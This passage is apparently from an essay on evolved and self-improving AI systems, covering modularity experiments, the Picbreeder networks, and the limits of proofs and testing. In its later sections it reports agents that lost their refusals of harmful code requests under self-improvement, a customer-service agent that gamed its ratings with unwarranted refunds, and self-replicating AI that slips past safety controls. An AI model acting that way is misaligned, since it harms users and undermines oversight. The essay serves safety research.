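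Later work found limits to this effect. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only when goals change at certain rates and can fail in other types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites kept changing each other's goals, but their gene networks did not become more modular at any setting the researchers tried.

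A second condition is simpler to arrange. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks. They selected one group on performance alone and the other on performance with a penalty for each connection, just as growing and maintaining nerves takes resources from an animal. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the task, which was to recognise whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both sides. A network can process the left and right halves separately and then combine the results.

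Networks selected only for performance weren't modular and adapted slowly to new conditions. Adding the connection cost made them significantly more modular and quicker to adapt. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) found that the same cost also produced modules made of smaller modules. Without the cost, this nested structure did not evolve, even when the task had it.

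How a search makes its changes also affects the designs it produces. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that the usual kind of mutation, which adds a random number to the strength of a connection, rarely leads to designs that are modular or have few connections. One reason may be that adding a random number to a missing connection, whose strength is zero, nearly always creates one, whereas multiplying zero by a random number leaves it at zero.

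These experiments support premise 2 as worded, because the tangled networks evolved under selection for performance *alone*. They also show that a small extra selection pressure can change the result, and that people can apply it even if they can't read the designs.

They even suggest that a long self-improving process might come to favour modular designs without anybody asking for them. If modular designs are easier to improve, they should have more successful descendants, so a search might favour them if it judged each design by its descendants, as Wang and colleagues did with coding agents. No experiment described here has tested this over many generations of self-improvement. A design can also be modular without being understood. Thompson and Layzell could divide the tone circuit into three parts but could not explain how the first one registered the length of a pulse.

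### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can produce exactly the same output but have very different internal structures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two networks that generate the same picture of a skull.

The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. A small neural network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Breeding changed the networks' weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. Visitors had no set target and could choose whatever looked interesting.

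Kumar and colleagues took the network that drew the skull and rearranged it into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

Because these networks work pixel by pixel, it is also possible to draw a picture of what each neuron does. In the evolved network, the pictures are orderly, with left-right symmetry that appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are a patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer.

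The two networks also respond differently when a single weight is changed. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose flattering examples for both networks, but they also published the full set.

They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information that belongs together, such as the shape shared by the skull's two sides, is stored in disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They compare it to badly written software that has the same logic copied into many files.

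The most likely explanation is that the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a face, and later versions built on that symmetry. Orderly structure can therefore carry over between generations, just as ignorance of how a design works can.

Evolution doesn't necessarily produce clearer designs than gradient descent. In Picbreeder, people chose which pictures to breed, and people like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and nobody guiding it. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. A system that pursues a higher score is more like that experiment than like Picbreeder.

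It is much less clear whether large language models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered nine every time. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten every time. This suggests that the model had more than one way of adding, but wrong answers are only indirect evidence of how it works inside. GPT-4 gets both right, but that doesn't show whether it has a single way of adding or just handles more cases correctly.

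Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) show in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that ordinary training can produce some order under the right conditions. They kept the evolved network's wiring, gave it new random weights and retrained it. Many of its neurons then produced symmetrical images. They also took a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, retraining it after each round. This cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left a more orderly network. Three standard pruning methods that cut the network to the same size did not make it more orderly.

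The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed for each picture. Do and colleagues measured order by changing one weight at a time and having an AI model judge whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Ordinary training never produced networks as orderly as the original evolved ones. The study covered only simple networks, so its results may not apply to those used in language models.

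For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. They found that the pictures people had bred were more evocative and diverse than the models' pictures, and that people seemed to take bigger leaps from one published picture to the next. They compared the pictures, not the insides of the networks, but their findings suggest that the results of such a search depend a good deal on who chooses.

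If orderly networks are also easier to change, a self-improving process would benefit from using them. A follow-up paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), retrained the evolved networks on variations of their pictures, such as a skull that opens and closes its mouth. It found that orderly networks resist losing what they have already learned.

### Proof and testing in place of understanding

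People who can't explain every version of a system could still ask for a proof that each one has a property they care about. A small, simple program can check a proof, however complicated the system is. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the search can discard any design that lacks a valid proof. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

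Proofs would also deal with changes that accumulate over many versions. If every version had to come with a proof that it kept a certain property, the thousandth version would have that property, and nobody would need to read the previous 999 to check.

But a proof covers only the property that somebody stated. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also has this property. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but somebody has to think of it. Sorting has a short and complete definition, whereas nobody has written one for "does no harm".

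A proof also applies only to a description of a machine, and the description may leave something out. The real tone circuit could tell a long pulse from a short one, but an engineer could have proved from its logic diagram that it couldn't, because its gates settle into the same state during both.

Tests examine the machine itself, but only for a limited time. Thompson and Layzell warned that even a simple circuit can work normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, perhaps permanently, with no outside disturbance. An evolutionary search will usually miss such a change because it tests so many circuits that each test must be short. If a circuit failed at random once an hour on average, one of Thompson's five-second tests would catch a failure only about once in 720 tries.

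More testing reduces uncertainty about rare failures only slowly. If a system passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. Strictly, the testing should start again after each change, because the changed system is a new one.

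Even partial understanding of a design can replace a lot of testing. Thompson and Layzell couldn't fully explain the tone circuit, but they knew that its input kept resetting it. The resets made the circuit very unlikely to fail after months of normal operation, which no test of reasonable length could have shown.

### Safety lost along the way

Self-improving systems can lose properties that nobody is measuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in self-improving AI agents, which they call misevolution.

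In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and wrote itself notes on strategies that had helped. Its language model did not change. In another, a search repeatedly altered an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it uses its language model, and kept the changes that helped it solve more programming problems. The researchers then tested both agents on requests for harmful code. Finally, they tried telling the first agent to treat its notes only as references and the second to pay attention to safety.

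| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result is especially useful here because anyone can read the workflow. It asks the model for three separate answers and then picks the best. Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to pick more detailed answers, including harmful ones. If that step always picks an answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. With a 36.3% chance of refusal each time, and assuming the attempts are independent, that happens 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% they measured. Independence is a crude assumption,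 because the model surely refuses some requests more reliably than others, but the calculation shows how a sensible change can remove most refusals.

Some losses were gradual and others sudden. Two models that trained on problems they made up became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved consistently for about 50 rounds, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it had started giving refunds to get good ratings.

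Tools that were safe in one setting also became unsafe in another. In tests, agents wrote a small tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might be malicious. On average, 65.5% of these second tasks went wrong. In nearly half those cases, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task needed.

Opacity was only a small part of the problem. The notes and the workflow were readable, and the researchers could explain the workflow's failure by examining it. The agents lost their caution because the process rewarded success at the task and nobody scored safety. Understanding each change would not have been enough to prevent this unless someone had also asked how the change affected refusals.

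### Breeding and spreading

People have often controlled processes they didn't understand. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They looked at the animals and chose which ones to breed.

Boudry was replying to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher. Their paper, *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two ways AI might evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment, and those that copy themselves most successfully become the most common.

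All the cases examined so far are closer to breeding. Thompson's software selected which circuits had offspring, Lenat deleted rules, and AI companies decide which models to train and release. The tone circuit was opaque for years but harmed nobody, because it could only change a voltage and could not copy itself. How dangerous a process is depends on what its products can do, which traits selection favors and whether people can stop it. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), also by Boudry, similarly argues that selection alone does not make AI selfish.

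Müller and colleagues accept that breeding is safer but doubt that the comparison with animals will hold. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they are concerned because animal breeders selected traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be harder to control.

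This is a good objection. A breeder can also judge a dog fairly well by living with it, whereas an AI system might pass every test and still behave differently in use. Even dog breeders lose traits they don't select for. Many flat-faced dogs struggle to breathe because breeders cared more about the shape of the face. Similarly, the coding agents stopped refusing harmful requests because the search selected agents only for solving problems.

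Things could get considerably worse without a breeder. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about the paper by Müller's group, compares safety controls to antibiotics. If AI systems could copy themselves freely, those that got around a control would leave more copies, just as resistant bacteria do. This could happen even if the systems didn't want anything, and people could fail to stop the code spreading even if they understood it perfectly.

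Boudry thinks today's systems are a long way from this and that many fears about AI are based on the mistaken assumption that it will have drives like an animal's. But he supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of AI agents that can replicate themselves, because such agents, like viruses, could kill people without wanting to.
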